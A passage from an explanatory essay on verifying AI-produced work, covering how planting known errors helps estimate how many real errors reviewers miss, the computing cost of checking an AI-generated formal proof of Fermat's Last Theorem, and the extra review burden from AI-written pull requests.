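The estimate also fails if real errors are harder to find than planted ones. An editor might plant misspelled names and wrong dates, while a model's errors are fluent sentences that misdescribe a study. If the 30 real errors that reviewers found are only 30% of the total, the report contains 100 and they have missed 70.

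Planting errors of different kinds helps. Suppose the reviewers find nine of ten planted slips that are obvious and three of ten planted misstatements that are plausible. The total is still 12 of 20, but the estimate now depends on which kinds of real errors they found.

| Real errors found | Estimated slips | Estimated misstatements | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 slips and 3 misstatements | 27 / 0.9 = 30 | 3 / 0.3 = 10 | 40 |
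| 18 slips and 12 misstatements | 18 / 0.9 = 20 | 12 / 0.3 = 40 | 60 |

The best errors to plant are probably ones that got past reviewers before. A software team could reuse faulty changes it had once approved, much as Shen and colleagues used patches that had passed the original tests. The team needs to be sure that the planted errors are errors. This can be difficult even in code, as the 32 disputed patches show, and it is harder still for a policy recommendation. People may also read more carefully if they know they are being tested, so the test may overstate how well they normally review.

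### What the evidence costs, and who pays

Formal proof used to take too much work to be practical for most mathematics. Hales says that people spent about 20 work-years formalising a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026, AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told Anthropic, which had submitted the proof, that he could not vouch for it until he had seen it compile. The company paid for the check by giving him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, volunteers and universities supplied much of the computing power.

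In software, the extra work often falls to reviewers. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a pull request looks finished but its purpose, testing or ownership is unclear. One of their respondents described a change that saves its author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour.

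Teams can shift some of that hour's work back to submitters by requiring evidence before review. Of the respondents, 66.5% said they wanted passing tests before reviewing an AI-written request, and 56.9% wanted a clear description. If the developer has to supply a test for repeated files, the colleague only has to check that the test is good.

Preparing 20 convincing planted errors at 15 minutes each would take a team five hours, and someone must make sure that none reaches the finished work. A team might therefore plant errors a few times a year to measure its reviewers, rather than for every request.

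Demanding evidence also burdens people who write everything themselves. Only 19.2% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they applied the same entry criteria to all requests, whoever wrote them. If a project asks everyone for independent tests and a detailed explanation, a volunteer fixing a small bug by hand may decide it is not worth the trouble. To demand this evidence only for AI-written requests, the project would first have to identify them.
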